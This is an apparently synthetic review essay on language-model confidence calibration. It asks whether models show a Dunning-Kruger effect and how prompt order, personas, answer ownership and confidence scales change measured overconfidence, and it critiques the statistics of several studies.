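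Kruger and Dunning's better evidence is about judgment itself. In one of their original studies, the weakest students were also worse at grading other students' grammar tests. In another, a short lesson in logic made weak students' self-assessments more accurate. Regression to the mean doesn't obviously predict either result. Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, had 383 undergraduates judge each of their answers on a 20-question English test. Low performers were highly confident in right and wrong answers alike, which could reflect either a lack of insight or a habit of choosing the highest confidence rating. Robert McIntosh and colleagues concluded in 2022 that unskilled people lack information but that their metacognition works as well as anyone else's. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) still describes the interpretation and measurement of the effect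 as debated.

### Weak models with high confidence

In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) gave four models 1,500 questions from each of four standard benchmarks, for a total of 24,000 trials. MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, ARC covers school science, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible ending to a short description, and TriviaQA is free-response trivia. Ghosh and Panday prompted the models for an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The least accurate model, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was also by far the most overconfident, which they compare to the human effect.

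Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested people as well as models in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions by applying logical rules to facts from Wikidata, so models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Five models answered all the questions, and 545 people recruited online answered ten each from a subset of 2,000. Participants could earn a bonus under a scheme that rewarded honest confidence ratings. The table gives the models' results on those 2,000 questions.

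| Study | Respondent | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and Panday | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 99.5% | 19 points |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 86% | 11 points |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 98% | 27 points |
| | Kimi K2 | 23% | 96% | 72 points |
| Sun and colleagues | o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 points |
| | GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 points |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 24 points |
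| | Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 95% | 33 points |
| | GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 60 points |
| | People | 66% | 70% | 4 points |

Sun and colleagues tested only models from before 2025, so their results are now out of date. The newest model in the table, Claude Haiku 4.5, came out in late 2025.

Across the nine models, accuracy ranges from 23% to 81%, while stated confidence stays between 85% and 99.5%. As on LifeEval, models could produce much the same pattern by giving a fixed response, such as 95% after every answer, regardless of their accuracy.

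In the human Dunning-Kruger effect, unskilled people overrate themselves but still tend to rate themselves lower than skilled people do. In Qazi (2025), a study of fact-checking, smaller models were less accurate than larger ones but more confident. This goes further than the human effect, and regression to the mean alone wouldn't produce it, because confidence falls as accuracy rises. But small and large models also differ in their training, perhaps including how they learned to report confidence, and a comparison by size can't separate the effects of training from those of low skill.

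The studies also test too few models to represent a population well. Ghosh and Panday's 24,000 trials measure each model's averages precisely, but their sample size for a claim about weak and strong models is four. They write that better-performing models were progressively better calibrated, but the most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a higher ECE than Haiku (0.185 against 0.122). An ordering at least this close to perfect would occur one time in six if the ranks were random. Accuracy and ECE also aren't independent, since accuracy is used to calculate ECE. Sun and colleagues' five models come from two companies.

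Neither study shows that the weaker models have less insight. Ghosh and Panday report how closely each model's confidence tracked whether it was right. The rank correlation was 0.163 for Kimi K2, 0.167 for Haiku and 0.090 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three are low, and Gemini, the most accurate model, had the lowest. Kruger and Dunning's explanation predicts the reverse, but this is weak evidence against it because Gemini's average confidence was 99.9% on three of the four benchmarks.

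Ghosh and Panday instead treat the spread of Haiku's confidence ratings, a standard deviation of 41, as a sign that it adjusted its confidence to the difficulty of the question. That figure is impossible, because on a scale from 0 to 100 with a mean of $m$, the standard deviation is at most $\sqrt{m(100-m)}$, which for Haiku's mean of 86 is about 35. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported standard deviation of 16.1 is also impossible, since its maximum is about 7. Either the software recorded some ratings outside the scale or the calculation is wrong. Ghosh and Panday also liken Haiku's underconfidence on HellaSwag to the humility of human experts, but its confidence was only 9 points too low there and was 42 points too high on TriviaQA.

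### Kimi K2's accuracy

Most of the apparent effect in Ghosh and Panday's study comes from Kimi K2, which got 3.9% right on TriviaQA and 6.6% on HellaSwag. HellaSwag questions have four possible endings, so guessing would get about 25%. Scoring this far below chance usually means that the answers were graded incorrectly, for example because the model wrote out the ending in full and the grading program accepted only a letter.

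Moonshot AI's own figures also suggest that Ghosh and Panday's scores for Kimi K2 are too low. *Kimi K2 Base*, the page that accompanies the model's public release, lists 89.5% on MMLU for the chat version, compared with Ghosh and Panday's 39.3%. It also lists 85.1% on TriviaQA for the base version, compared with their 4%. The TriviaQA comparison is imperfect because the base version hasn't had chat training and saw five worked examples first, but it is hard to believe that chat training erased the answers to four in five trivia questions. On SimpleQA, another test of factual recall, Moonshot AI reports 31.0% for the chat version and 23.3% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Ghosh and Panday's trivia results, Flash scored far higher than Kimi K2, at 57%.

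The grading may have been too strict for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 60% on TriviaQA, while Moonshot AI's page lists 76% for Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024. Ghosh and Panday don't explain how they extracted or graded the answers, or say which version of Kimi K2 they used. They describe it as a reasoning model with extended thinking, but Moonshot AI describes the original chat version as "without long thinking". The exact fault is unclear, but missing knowledge is very unlikely to explain most of the wrong answers.

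If Kimi K2 really knew 85% of the trivia answers, its average confidence of 98% would be 13 points too high instead of 94 points. The study would then have no very weak model, and the other three models don't show a clear pattern.

A similar doubt applies to GPT-3.5's score of 35% in Sun and colleagues' study. Random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so ignorance alone can't explain the score. The model may have strongly favoured either "yes" or "no". If so, its 60 points of overconfidence partly reflect a habit in how it answered the questions, as well as in how it rated its confidence.

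### Low ability at what?

Kruger and Dunning's effect is about people with low ability, but studies of models also use the name for patterns across questions or topics. Sun and colleagues apply it to the way accuracy changes with stated confidence. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 26 points for each 10-point drop in confidence, so it was most overconfident on the answers it rated as least certain. People's accuracy fell by only about 5 points for the same drop, and those who said 50% were right slightly more often than that. Sun and colleagues call the models' steep slope a stark manifestation of the Dunning-Kruger effect. By this definition, however, the effect is strongest in the two most accurate models, o1 and GPT-4o, which had the steepest slopes.

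A steep slope doesn't imply poor insight either. GPT-4o's confidence ratings had a standard deviation of only about 5 points, and its accuracy was about 14 points lower when its confidence was lower by that amount. For people, the standard deviation was 20 points, and a difference of that size went with a difference in accuracy of about 10 points. By this rough comparison, GPT-4o's confidence was at least as informative as people's, but its ratings were concentrated near the top of the scale. Sun and colleagues didn't sort the people by ability, so their study doesn't test for the original effect in humans. Even if they had, each person answered only ten questions, so much of the difference between participants would have been luck.

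*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) looks for the effect both between models and within a single model across programming languages. Six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and the much smaller Mistral 7B, answered multiple-choice questions about 37 languages. One question asked which variables take a dollar sign in Perl. The researchers report that weaker models overestimated themselves more than stronger ones, with Mistral and Phi-3 more overconfident than GPT-4o. They also report that individual models overestimated themselves more in languages they were bad at. Models were more overconfident about rare languages, such as COBOL and Ceylon, than about Python and JavaScript.

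The result within a single model is hard to distinguish from the hard-easy effect, with programming languages in place of easy and hard quizzes. Comparing languages could still be a fair test of Kruger and Dunning's idea, since a programmer can be good at Python and bad at COBOL. But the test would need to show that the model is worse at judging COBOL answers than Python answers, not merely that its confidence fell less than its accuracy.

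The study measured confidence in two ways. One was a rating between 0 and 1. For the other, the researchers showed the model pairs of questions, asked which it was more confident of answering, and turned the choices into ratings with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. They then rescaled the ratings so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. These ratings are reasonable for ranking questions, but they aren't probabilities of being right. A model that gets 90% of its answers right and one that gets 30% right could both have an average rating of 0.5, which would make the strong model look underconfident by 40 points and the weak one overconfident by 20. The study's suggestion that strong models may become underconfident is based on this measure.

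The main statistics don't support the conclusion either. The study reports a correlation of 0.775 between true performance and "overestimation", which it calculates here as the ordinary rating minus the pairwise one, without subtracting accuracy. The correlation is also positive, which, taken at face value, means that overestimation is greater where performance is better. The text describes it that way, but the abstract claims the opposite. The study gives the same correlation and p-value (about 0.00000002) for languages and for models. That p-value is plausible for 37 languages, but with six models a correlation of 0.775 would have a p-value of about 0.07.

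Because they had only six models, the researchers also created extra participants by giving models different personas, rewording the prompt, or sampling several answers at a setting that makes the output more random. The reported correlation was highest, at 0.821, for random sampling. These participants are repeated runs of the same models, so two runs of one model differ in luck rather than skill. An effect that gets stronger under those conditions would look more like regression to the mean than incompetence. The researchers leave open whether the effect is cognitive or statistical.

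### Telling the two explanations apart

A better test would need dozens of models of widely varying skill, all answering the same questions. Researchers could rank the models on one half of the questions and measure overconfidence on the other half, so that the same lucky or unlucky answers don't affect both the ranking and the overconfidence score. They would also have to check the answers of any model that scored below chance.

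Even a clean result of that kind would show only that weak models are more overconfident. Kruger and Dunning's explanation also requires them to be worse at telling good answers from bad ones, which researchers have to measure separately from average confidence. One way is to copy the original grammar study and have each model grade a fixed set of answers written by others, half of them wrong. If the score depends on how a model ranks the answers rather than how generously it grades them, a tendency to rate its own work at 95% won't affect the result. The psychological explanation predicts that models that are bad at COBOL will also be bad at spotting other models' COBOL mistakes, and that models with the poorest judgment will be the most overconfident, even among those with the same accuracy.

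Training a model allows a more direct experiment than is possible with students. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* proposes checking whether different ways of training a model improve both its performance and its judgment of that performance. Researchers could train a model on COBOL without any examples of confidence ratings, then test whether it became better at detecting wrong COBOL answers and stopped claiming 95% confidence in its own. If its judgment improved and its overconfidence fell by more than the gain in accuracy alone would produce, that would favor Kruger and Dunning's explanation. If it still claimed 95% confidence and looked better calibrated only because more of its answers were right, their explanation would not be needed.

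## How the question is put: order, persona and ownership of the answer

Most of the studies described so far asked a model for an answer and a confidence rating in the same prompt. A different prompt can produce a very different rating from the same model on the same questions. When GPT-4o answered a set of hard trivia questions and then estimated how many it had got right, its estimates averaged 78%. When it didn't answer the questions and only estimated how many it could get right, its estimates averaged 25%. Its accuracy was 36% in both cases, so it looked 42 points overconfident after answering and 11 points underconfident without answering.

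People's confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it, as Gigerenzer and colleagues found when they compared people's confidence in single answers with their estimates of how many they had got right in total. A shift like GPT-4o's therefore doesn't prove that its ratings are meaningless. Only some changes to a question should change the answer.

### Estimating a score without taking the test

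The trivia figures come from *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which adapts Moore and Healy's quiz for language models. The main experiment tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all released in the first half of 2024 and far behind the best models of late 2026. Moore and Healy's original questions weren't available, so Xu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, and the expert ones came from GPQA, which was written by people who have a PhD or are working towards one.

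The study's standard prompt asked for an answer and a rating of the model's confidence in it. A "quiz" prompt had the model answer ten questions and estimate how many it had got right. The answer-free prompt had the model read ten questions and estimate, from 0 to 10, how many it could answer correctly, while a separate prompt had it answer them. The table shows the change in ECE, in percentage points, from the standard prompt to the answer-free one.

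| Questions | Llama-3-70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 2.1 → 10.3 | 2.3 → 11.3 | 2.9 → 6.1 |
| College biology | 1.4 → 17.1 | 4.2 → 17.1 | 4.0 → 3.6 |
| High-school chemistry | 20.7 → 11.0 | 30.9 → 9.0 | 12.5 → 9.5 |
| High-school physics | 28.4 → 20.7 | 40.9 → 27.3 | 20.6 → 14.7 |
| College physics | 32.8 → 15.0 | 37.0 → 2.0 | 25.3 → 17.0 |
| College chemistry | 29.9 → 6.0 | 35.9 → 9.0 | 31.1 → 21.0 |
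| Expert biology | 29.9 → 11.4 | 39.9 → 10.0 | 20.1 → 10.0 |
| Expert physics | 47.0 → 16.7 | 55.6 → 16.7 | 43.4 → 21.1 |
| Expert chemistry | 50.7 → 22.2 | 51.8 → 21.7 | 48.5 → 16.1 |
| Average | 27.0 → 14.5 | 33.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 13.2 |

The bottom row averages the nine rows above it. The paper's own column of averages appears to swap Claude and GPT-4o, so the 58.4% reduction in ECE reported for GPT-4o seems to be Claude's. GPT-4o's reduction was about 43%.

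The answer-free prompt helped most on hard questions. On expert physics, Llama's ECE fell from 47.0 to 16.7, but on high-school biology it rose from 2.1 to 10.3. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can cause underconfidence on easy questions. A prompt that lowered every estimate would produce the same pattern, since it would reduce calibration error where confidence was too high and increase it where confidence was about right.

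As well as dropping, Llama's estimates responded more to difficulty with the answer-free prompt than with the standard one. With the answer-free prompt, Llama got 34% of the expert physics questions and 88% of the high-school biology questions right. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so its estimates must have averaged at most 51% for the physics and at least 78% for the biology. With the standard prompt, the same calculation suggests averages of about 82% and 90%, assuming that Llama was overconfident throughout on the physics.

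In a straight-line fit across the nine subjects, GPT-4o's average estimates, which the paper reports directly, rise by 0.51 points for each point of accuracy with the quiz prompt and by 0.78 points with the answer-free prompt. For Moore and Healy's participants, the figure between the hard and easy quizzes was about 0.88. The comparison is rough because their quizzes covered a much wider range of difficulty. GPT-4o was also overconfident on all nine subjects, including the easiest, where people tend to underestimate themselves.

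### What the answer-free prompt changes

With the answer-free prompt, the model gives its confidence before the answer instead of after it, it gives a total instead of a rating for each answer, and the conversation doesn't include the answers. Any of these differences from the standard prompt could lower the ECE.

Asking a model to estimate its total score can lower measured overconfidence because its mistakes about individual questions can cancel out. If a model expects to get only the first five of ten questions right but instead gets only the last five right, its estimate of five is still correct. It looks well calibrated even though it can't tell which of its answers are correct.

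The quiz prompt helps separate these effects because it asks for a total but still has the model answer the questions. The average ECE for each prompt was as follows:

| Model | Standard prompt | Quiz prompt | Answer-free prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

Switching to totals accounts for about half of GPT-4o's improvement, a small part of Llama's and none of Claude's. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in four other models on expert physics questions. In all four, average confidence differed by no more than about 6 points between the standard and quiz prompts, but was 7 to 28 points lower with the answer-free prompt than with the quiz prompt. The smaller Llama-3-8B, for example, averaged 82% with the standard prompt, 81% with the quiz prompt and 53% with the answer-free prompt.

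Most of the effect therefore seems to depend on whether the model has already answered. The experiment can't show whether this is due to the timing of the estimate or the presence of the answers. Researchers could test this by asking for the estimate first and the answers afterwards, in the same conversation, or by having the model rate each question separately without answering it.

Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer dominates the model's processing, so the model falls back on a typical confidence rating, but they say the mechanism is unclear. A simpler possibility is that having an answer already in the conversation pushes the confidence rating up. Other researchers have tested this idea more directly.

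The method may also work differently on newer models. A reasoning model could answer all ten questions in its written working, even though the prompt doesn't ask for answers, and then base its estimate on how many it was sure of. Similarly, a person who reads a quiz question can hardly avoid thinking of an answer.

Two details make the results look less solid than the paper suggests. The ECE of 6 points it reports for GPT-4o's answer-free estimates on the trivia questions is impossible if confidence averaged 25% and accuracy 36%, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the two, which is 11 points. Asking about five questions at a time instead of ten also raised GPT-4o's average ECE from 13.2 to 17.2 points, although the paper describes the method as robust to the number of questions in a prompt. Shuffling the questions made little difference.

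### Personas and the missing other person

Moore and Healy also measured overplacement, which involves comparing oneself with others. Xu and colleagues adapted this test by giving the models personas. For each subject, they told the model that it was an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and then had it answer questions. In a separate prompt, they described someone called A in the same terms and asked the model how many of the ten questions A could answer.

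All three models gave high confidence estimates when playing an expert and low ones when playing a layman, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Xu and colleagues conclude that stated confidence follows the stereotype of the role rather than the model's performance.

But the estimates for A look sensible, because experts in physics know more physics than laymen. They look wrong only because the study compares them with the scores of a model answering in those roles. Suppose a physics professor predicts that a ten-year-old would get two quiz questions right, then takes the quiz herself while pretending to be ten and gets nine right. Her score wouldn't show that her prediction was seven points too low. Likewise, a model told that it is a layman can still answer physics questions correctly, and the prompt doesn't instruct it to get any wrong.

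The formula raises a separate problem. Moore and Healy's measure, given in the first section, can be rearranged as

$$\text{overplacement} = (E[X_i] - x_i) - (E[X_j] - x_j)$$

which is how much a person overestimates herself minus how much she overestimates the other person. Xu and colleagues subtract in the opposite order:

$$\text{their score} = (E[X_j] - x_j) - (E[X_i] - x_i)$$

This reverses the sign. Suppose a model expects 7 correct answers from itself and 9 from an expert, but gets 6 right in both roles. Moore and Healy's formula gives −2, meaning that the model places itself too low relative to the expert. The other formula gives +2, which the paper calls overplacement. Its finding of "overplacement" towards experts and "underplacement" towards laymen should therefore be read, in Moore and Healy's terms, as the models placing themselves too low against experts and too high against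 laymen.

Even with the right sign, the score doesn't measure what Moore and Healy measured. Their $x_j$ was the real score of another participant who had taken the same quiz. In the model study, $x_i$ and $x_j$ both come from the same model and are nearly equal, so they mostly cancel. This leaves the difference between the model's estimate for itself and its estimate for A, with nothing to show whether that difference is too large.

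A closer replication of the original study would need someone else's actual results. Researchers could ask a model to predict how a group of physics students, or another model, scored on questions they had answered. They would also have to decide whom the model should compare itself with. Moore and Healy's participants estimated the score of someone much like themselves, from the same study. It isn't obvious whether the equivalent for Claude 3 Sonnet is another language model, an earlier version of Claude or a member of the public.

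A second set of personas avoids some of these problems. Xu and colleagues told the models that they were, for example, an Asian woman in a certain age group, and used the same description when asking for answers and for estimates. The models again gave their estimates without answering the questions. Accuracy barely changed across personas, but Llama and Claude gave lower estimates as women than as men, and lower estimates as people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than as people of the ages in between. GPT-4o's estimates varied much less. The paper contradicts itself on race, describing Asian personas as more confident than others in its list of contributions but as underconfident in its conclusion.

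These shifts are harder to defend than the ones for experts and laymen, because the description gave no information about how many physics questions the model would get right. In research on people, a confidence gap between men and women is a difference between respondents, but here a single model changes its estimate of its own score depending on the persona it is given. The number may be a prediction of what such a person would write rather than a report on the model.

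### Putting the answer in someone else's mouth

The input to a chat model is a transcript in which special markers separate the user's messages from the model's own. Researchers can write anything into either part, including an answer the model never gave. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used this to test whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it.

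They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and placed an answer either in the model's turn or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They measured confidence as a percentage, as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", and as the probability the model assigned to the word "true" when asked whether the answer was right. The table shows how many points higher confidence was, on average, when the answer appeared in the model's own turn.

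| Model | Percentage | Phrase | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 23.7 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5 | 41.6 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 35.4 | 46.1 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.1 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.1 | 19.8 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.2 | 22.2 | 7.6 |

Every difference is positive. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, is the newest model in the table and shows the effect clearly, though it is no longer close to the frontier. The difference ranges from 1.5 points when the larger Llama states its confidence as a percentage to 46 points when the larger Qwen uses phrases. It doesn't shrink consistently in bigger models.

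Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias, but the name fits the experiment only loosely because most of the answers in the model's turn weren't its own. The researchers inserted each question's four options there one at a time, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and the model would usually have picked something else. A comparable test for a person would use an answer sheet that somebody else had filled in, closely imitating her handwriting.

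They found the same pattern on tasks without listed options, where they describe the answers as generated by the model, so the effect isn't limited to planted answers. When the answer was in the model's own turn, the six open models' percentages were on average 10 points higher for school mathematics problems and 17 points higher for open-ended versions of the MMLU questions.

The wording of the prompts also differed, along with the position of the answer. When the answer was in the model's turn, the percentage prompt asked about "your answer". When it was in the user's message, the prompt introduced a question "with answer" and asked about "the answer". This could account for some of the difference in confidence. It also weakens Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' argument about sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users. They reason that a sycophantic model would be more confident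 in the user's answers, but they found the opposite. However, the user never claimed to believe the answer, so a sycophantic model had no stated opinion to agree with.

The researchers recommend moving the answer into the user's message as an easy way to improve calibration, and on their data it works. Since exactly one option in four was right, average confidence across the four should have been 25%. Depending on the measure, it was roughly 50% to 79% for answers in the model's turn and 34% to 61% for answers in the user's message. With confidence so far above accuracy, almost anything that lowers it will improve the ECE. A prompt that took 15 points off every rating would help too, so the improvement doesn't confirm the researchers' suggestion that the model is judging the answer more objectively.

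The chat format isn't the main source of miscalibration either. With confidence measured by token probability, training a base model into a chat model added 13 points to the ECE on average, and the chat format added fewer than 3.

### Hiding a model's first answer

A better test of ownership would use answers that the model had chosen itself. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, using questions about the latitude of cities. In one, the model had to choose between 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak.

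After the model chose, the researchers asked again and let it change its answer. In some trials the transcript showed its first answer, and in others they had replaced that answer with "xx". They also gave it the answer of another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. They had invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. An experiment on people couldn't exactly copy the trials that hid the first answer, because people would remember what they had just chosen.

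Confidence here means token probability, not a number the model states in its answer. Kumaran and colleagues took the probability the model assigned to each option's letter and rescaled it to match accuracy as closely as possible on a separate set of questions.

Gemma 3 12B, the model they studied most closely, ended with a different answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence in that option by 21 points. When the first answer was visible and the adviser gave no answer, the model never switched. Some of the switching in the hidden trials was not a change of mind, because the model was answering afresh and the software chose its words partly at random.

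With no advice, GPT-4o's confidence in its first choice rose by 14 points between the two questions if the choice was visible and fell by 15 if it was hidden. Whether GPT-4o looked overconfident or underconfident compared with its earlier judgment therefore depended on which version it saw, even though the question and the available facts were the same. The prompt in the hidden condition mentioned that "xx" had replaced the original answer, which might have suggested that something was wrong with it. That can't explain Gemma 3 12B's result, because hiding the answer left its average confidence almost unchanged.

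The researchers also tested whether the effect arose because Gemma simply copied whatever answer it saw. They gave it an easy task, choosing the even number out of two, and displayed the wrong answer as its own. Gemma rejected that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was its real one, a difference too large for copying to explain.

They also told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. The effect disappeared, and Gemma changed its answer in 33.2% of trials when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This is the best evidence that ownership matters, because the answer was as visible as before. But the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which may have made Gemma less likely to rely on the answer.

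The same models were also easy to talk out of their answers. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, disagreement lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, while agreement raised it by about the right amount. When the adviser disagreed, GPT-4o abandoned 84% of its visible answers, slightly less than the 88% it abandoned when they were hidden. GPT-4o would have appeared overconfident in a test without an adviser and underconfident in a test with one who disagreed.

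### Attachment to one's own choices

Kumaran and colleagues compare their result to choice-supportive bias, people's tendency to favor an option because they chose it. For example, after choosing between two attractive options, people tend to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Kumaran and colleagues cite a perceptual experiment in which participants watched moving dots, chose between two directions and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards the direction they had just chosen.

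*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025) stays closer to the human research by giving 19 models memory and evaluation tasks adapted from studies of people. It reports that models may describe or rate options in ways that support their earlier choices.

Psychologists have several explanations for the human bias, and not all of them could apply to a model. One is that people avoid regret by persuading themselves they chose well. Another is that committing to a choice saves the effort of keeping every possibility in mind. A third is that people treat their own choices as evidence. For example, someone who picked "liqueur" for absinthe and can't remember why may sensibly assume she had a reason.

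The last explanation is the most promising for models, because an answer in the model's turn is usually one to which it assigned a high probability. It would also explain why the effect vanished when the prompt credited the answer to another model. But once the dots have gone, a person's choice is partly a record of what she saw, so it can carry information she no longer has. Gemma had the same question and the same knowledge both times, so its first answer gave it no new information. It is therefore sensible for the person to treat her earlier choice as extra evidence, but a mistake for the model to do so, even if both keep their first answers equally often.

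Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes instead that stated confidence mainly reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer, while token probability follows the evidence for that answer. This would fit the higher ratings for answers in the model's own turn, since the transcript shows the model as already committed to them. It fits less well with the experiment on hidden answers, where token probability also rose.

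### When wording should matter

Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, argued from this sort of sensitivity that models had no internally coherent sense of confidence. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2, all now old, on 187 questions about causation. They then asked the models to reconsider, assuming that a confident model would keep its answer.

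After the prompt "Please think again carefully", GPT-4o kept 83% of its answers, GPT-4-turbo 39% and Mistral 13%. The researchers also tried a prompt explaining that they always ask for a double-check, which they sent after the model had given a confidence score. With this version, GPT-4o kept 98% of its answers, GPT-4-turbo 65% and Mistral 98%.

But these prompts don't mean the same thing. A student whose teacher tells her to think again will suspect she made a mistake, and she will be less worried if the teacher says it to everybody. If she has just claimed to be 95% sure, she may be reluctant to back down. People would probably also keep different numbers of answers under the two prompts, and psychologists wouldn't conclude from this that they had no sense of confidence.

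GPT-4-turbo's response to the hint is more damaging. On 250 logic questions, it changed 98% of its wrong answers when asked to think again, but it also changed 83% of its right ones. This suggests that the changes depended mostly on the request and little on the answers themselves.

Xia (2026), in *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness*, sets a more useful standard than consistency alone. Confidence should stay the same when the prompt or answer is reworded without changing its meaning, and it should change when the answer's meaning changes. Xia found that confidence estimates often shifted when the prompt changed and often failed to respond to changes in the answer's content.

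By this standard, some of the shifts in these experiments are harmless. An estimate of a total and a rating of one answer are different quantities, so different numbers for them don't contradict each other. The same is true of the estimated scores of an expert and a layman. The shifts caused by demographic personas fail the standard, because telling a model that it is a 60-year-old woman doesn't change what it has learned about chemistry.

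Moving an answer between the user's turn and the model's is less clear-cut. Who gave an answer can be evidence about whether it is right, and a model that is usually better informed than its users could reasonably trust its own answers a little more than theirs. But the question and the options were the same, and the user's message gave no reason to doubt the answer, so a difference of 35 points is hard to justify.

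How much a shift in ratings matters also depends on the claim. If a prompt lowers every rating by 20 points, the ranking of the answers stays the same, and so does the AUROC. A company that sends the lowest-rated tenth of answers to a human checker would still send the same ones. But measured overconfidence falls by 20 points, because it compares the ratings with accuracy on a fixed scale. Sun and colleagues found GPT-4o overconfident by 26 points, which is less than Qwen3 30B's percentages moved when the answer changed position. The two results come from different models and questions, but a figure of that size is weak evidence of overconfidence unless it stays similar across several reasonable prompts.

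Human overconfidence scores have the same weakness in principle. Psychologists can tolerate it partly because they have theories that predict which changes should matter. Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory predicted that people would be overconfident about single answers but would not overestimate how many they got right, so the disagreement between the two measures supported the theory. The closest equivalent for language models is the experiment in which researchers credited Gemma's answer to another model. The effect disappeared, as it should if it came from ownership.

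None of these researchers tried their variations on people, so nobody knows whether a person's confidence would move as far as a model's or in the same direction. Much of this would be easy to test. For example, researchers could wait until participants had forgotten a quiz, show them a set of answers to it, and tell half that the answers were their own and half that they were a stranger's.

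## How the answer is given: confidence scales and response options

A model's overconfidence score can also change when only the confidence scale changes. Most of the studies so far used a scale from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1 and treated the model's answer as a probability. Models use very few of the numbers on such a scale, which makes some of the standard statistics unreliable.

### A few favorite numbers

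Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models from Meta and Alibaba. None is among the strongest models of late 2026. The questions came from MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (which tests for common misconceptions). After each answer, the model had to rate its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

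The three most common numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of each model's replies. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers, and one used only 15.

| Model | Commonest reply | Share of all replies | Accuracy when giving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% |
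| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% |

Each model's most common confidence score stayed the same across all three benchmarks, although the model's accuracy differed between them. When Gemini gave a confidence of 100, it was right 83% of the time on MMLU and 75% on TruthfulQA.

Rounding doesn't explain gaps of this size, because rounding a whole number to the nearest five moves it by at most two points and can't turn 79 into 100. The more serious problem is that Gemini gave 100 to most of its right answers and most of its wrong ones.

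Gemini 3.1 Pro's 75% accuracy on GSM8K looks more like a grading problem than a lack of ability, because strong models had largely mastered the benchmark before 2025. The study's AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini is also impossible given its other figures. Well over half of Gemini's wrong answers received a confidence of 100, and no right answer can rank above those, so even a perfect ranking of the other answers could not have raised the AUROC above about 0.62. The clustering is easier to believe, since other researchers have found it with different models and questions.

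### How people round

People round their answers too. Michael and colleagues, whose models mostly gave multiples of five on LifeEval, cite Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) for the human parallel. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) gives more detailed evidence from a long-running survey that asks older Americans for the percent chance of events such as living to 75 or leaving an inheritance. Depending on the question, only 0.6% to 7.1% of responses were not multiples of five. In Dai and Wang's study, 3.5% to 11.3% of models' responses were not, so people seem to round at least as much as models.

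People's round numbers cluster less at the top of the scale, though. Asked for their chance of living to 75, 22% of respondents said 50, and another 20% said 0 or 100. Some researchers suspect that people say 50 when they have no idea. About half of the respondents also gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle. The comparison with models is loose because these are forecasts by thousands of people, while the model results are one model's ratings of its own answers.

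People and models may also round for different reasons. Manski and Molinari suggest that people round to keep communication simple or to convey that they have only a rough idea. Dai and Wang attribute models' rounding to how common round numbers are in training text, though they didn't examine any. They did find that two open models put over 90% of the token probability on multiples of five, so the rounding isn't just a result of the software always picking the most likely number.

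### Changing the steps, the floor and the range

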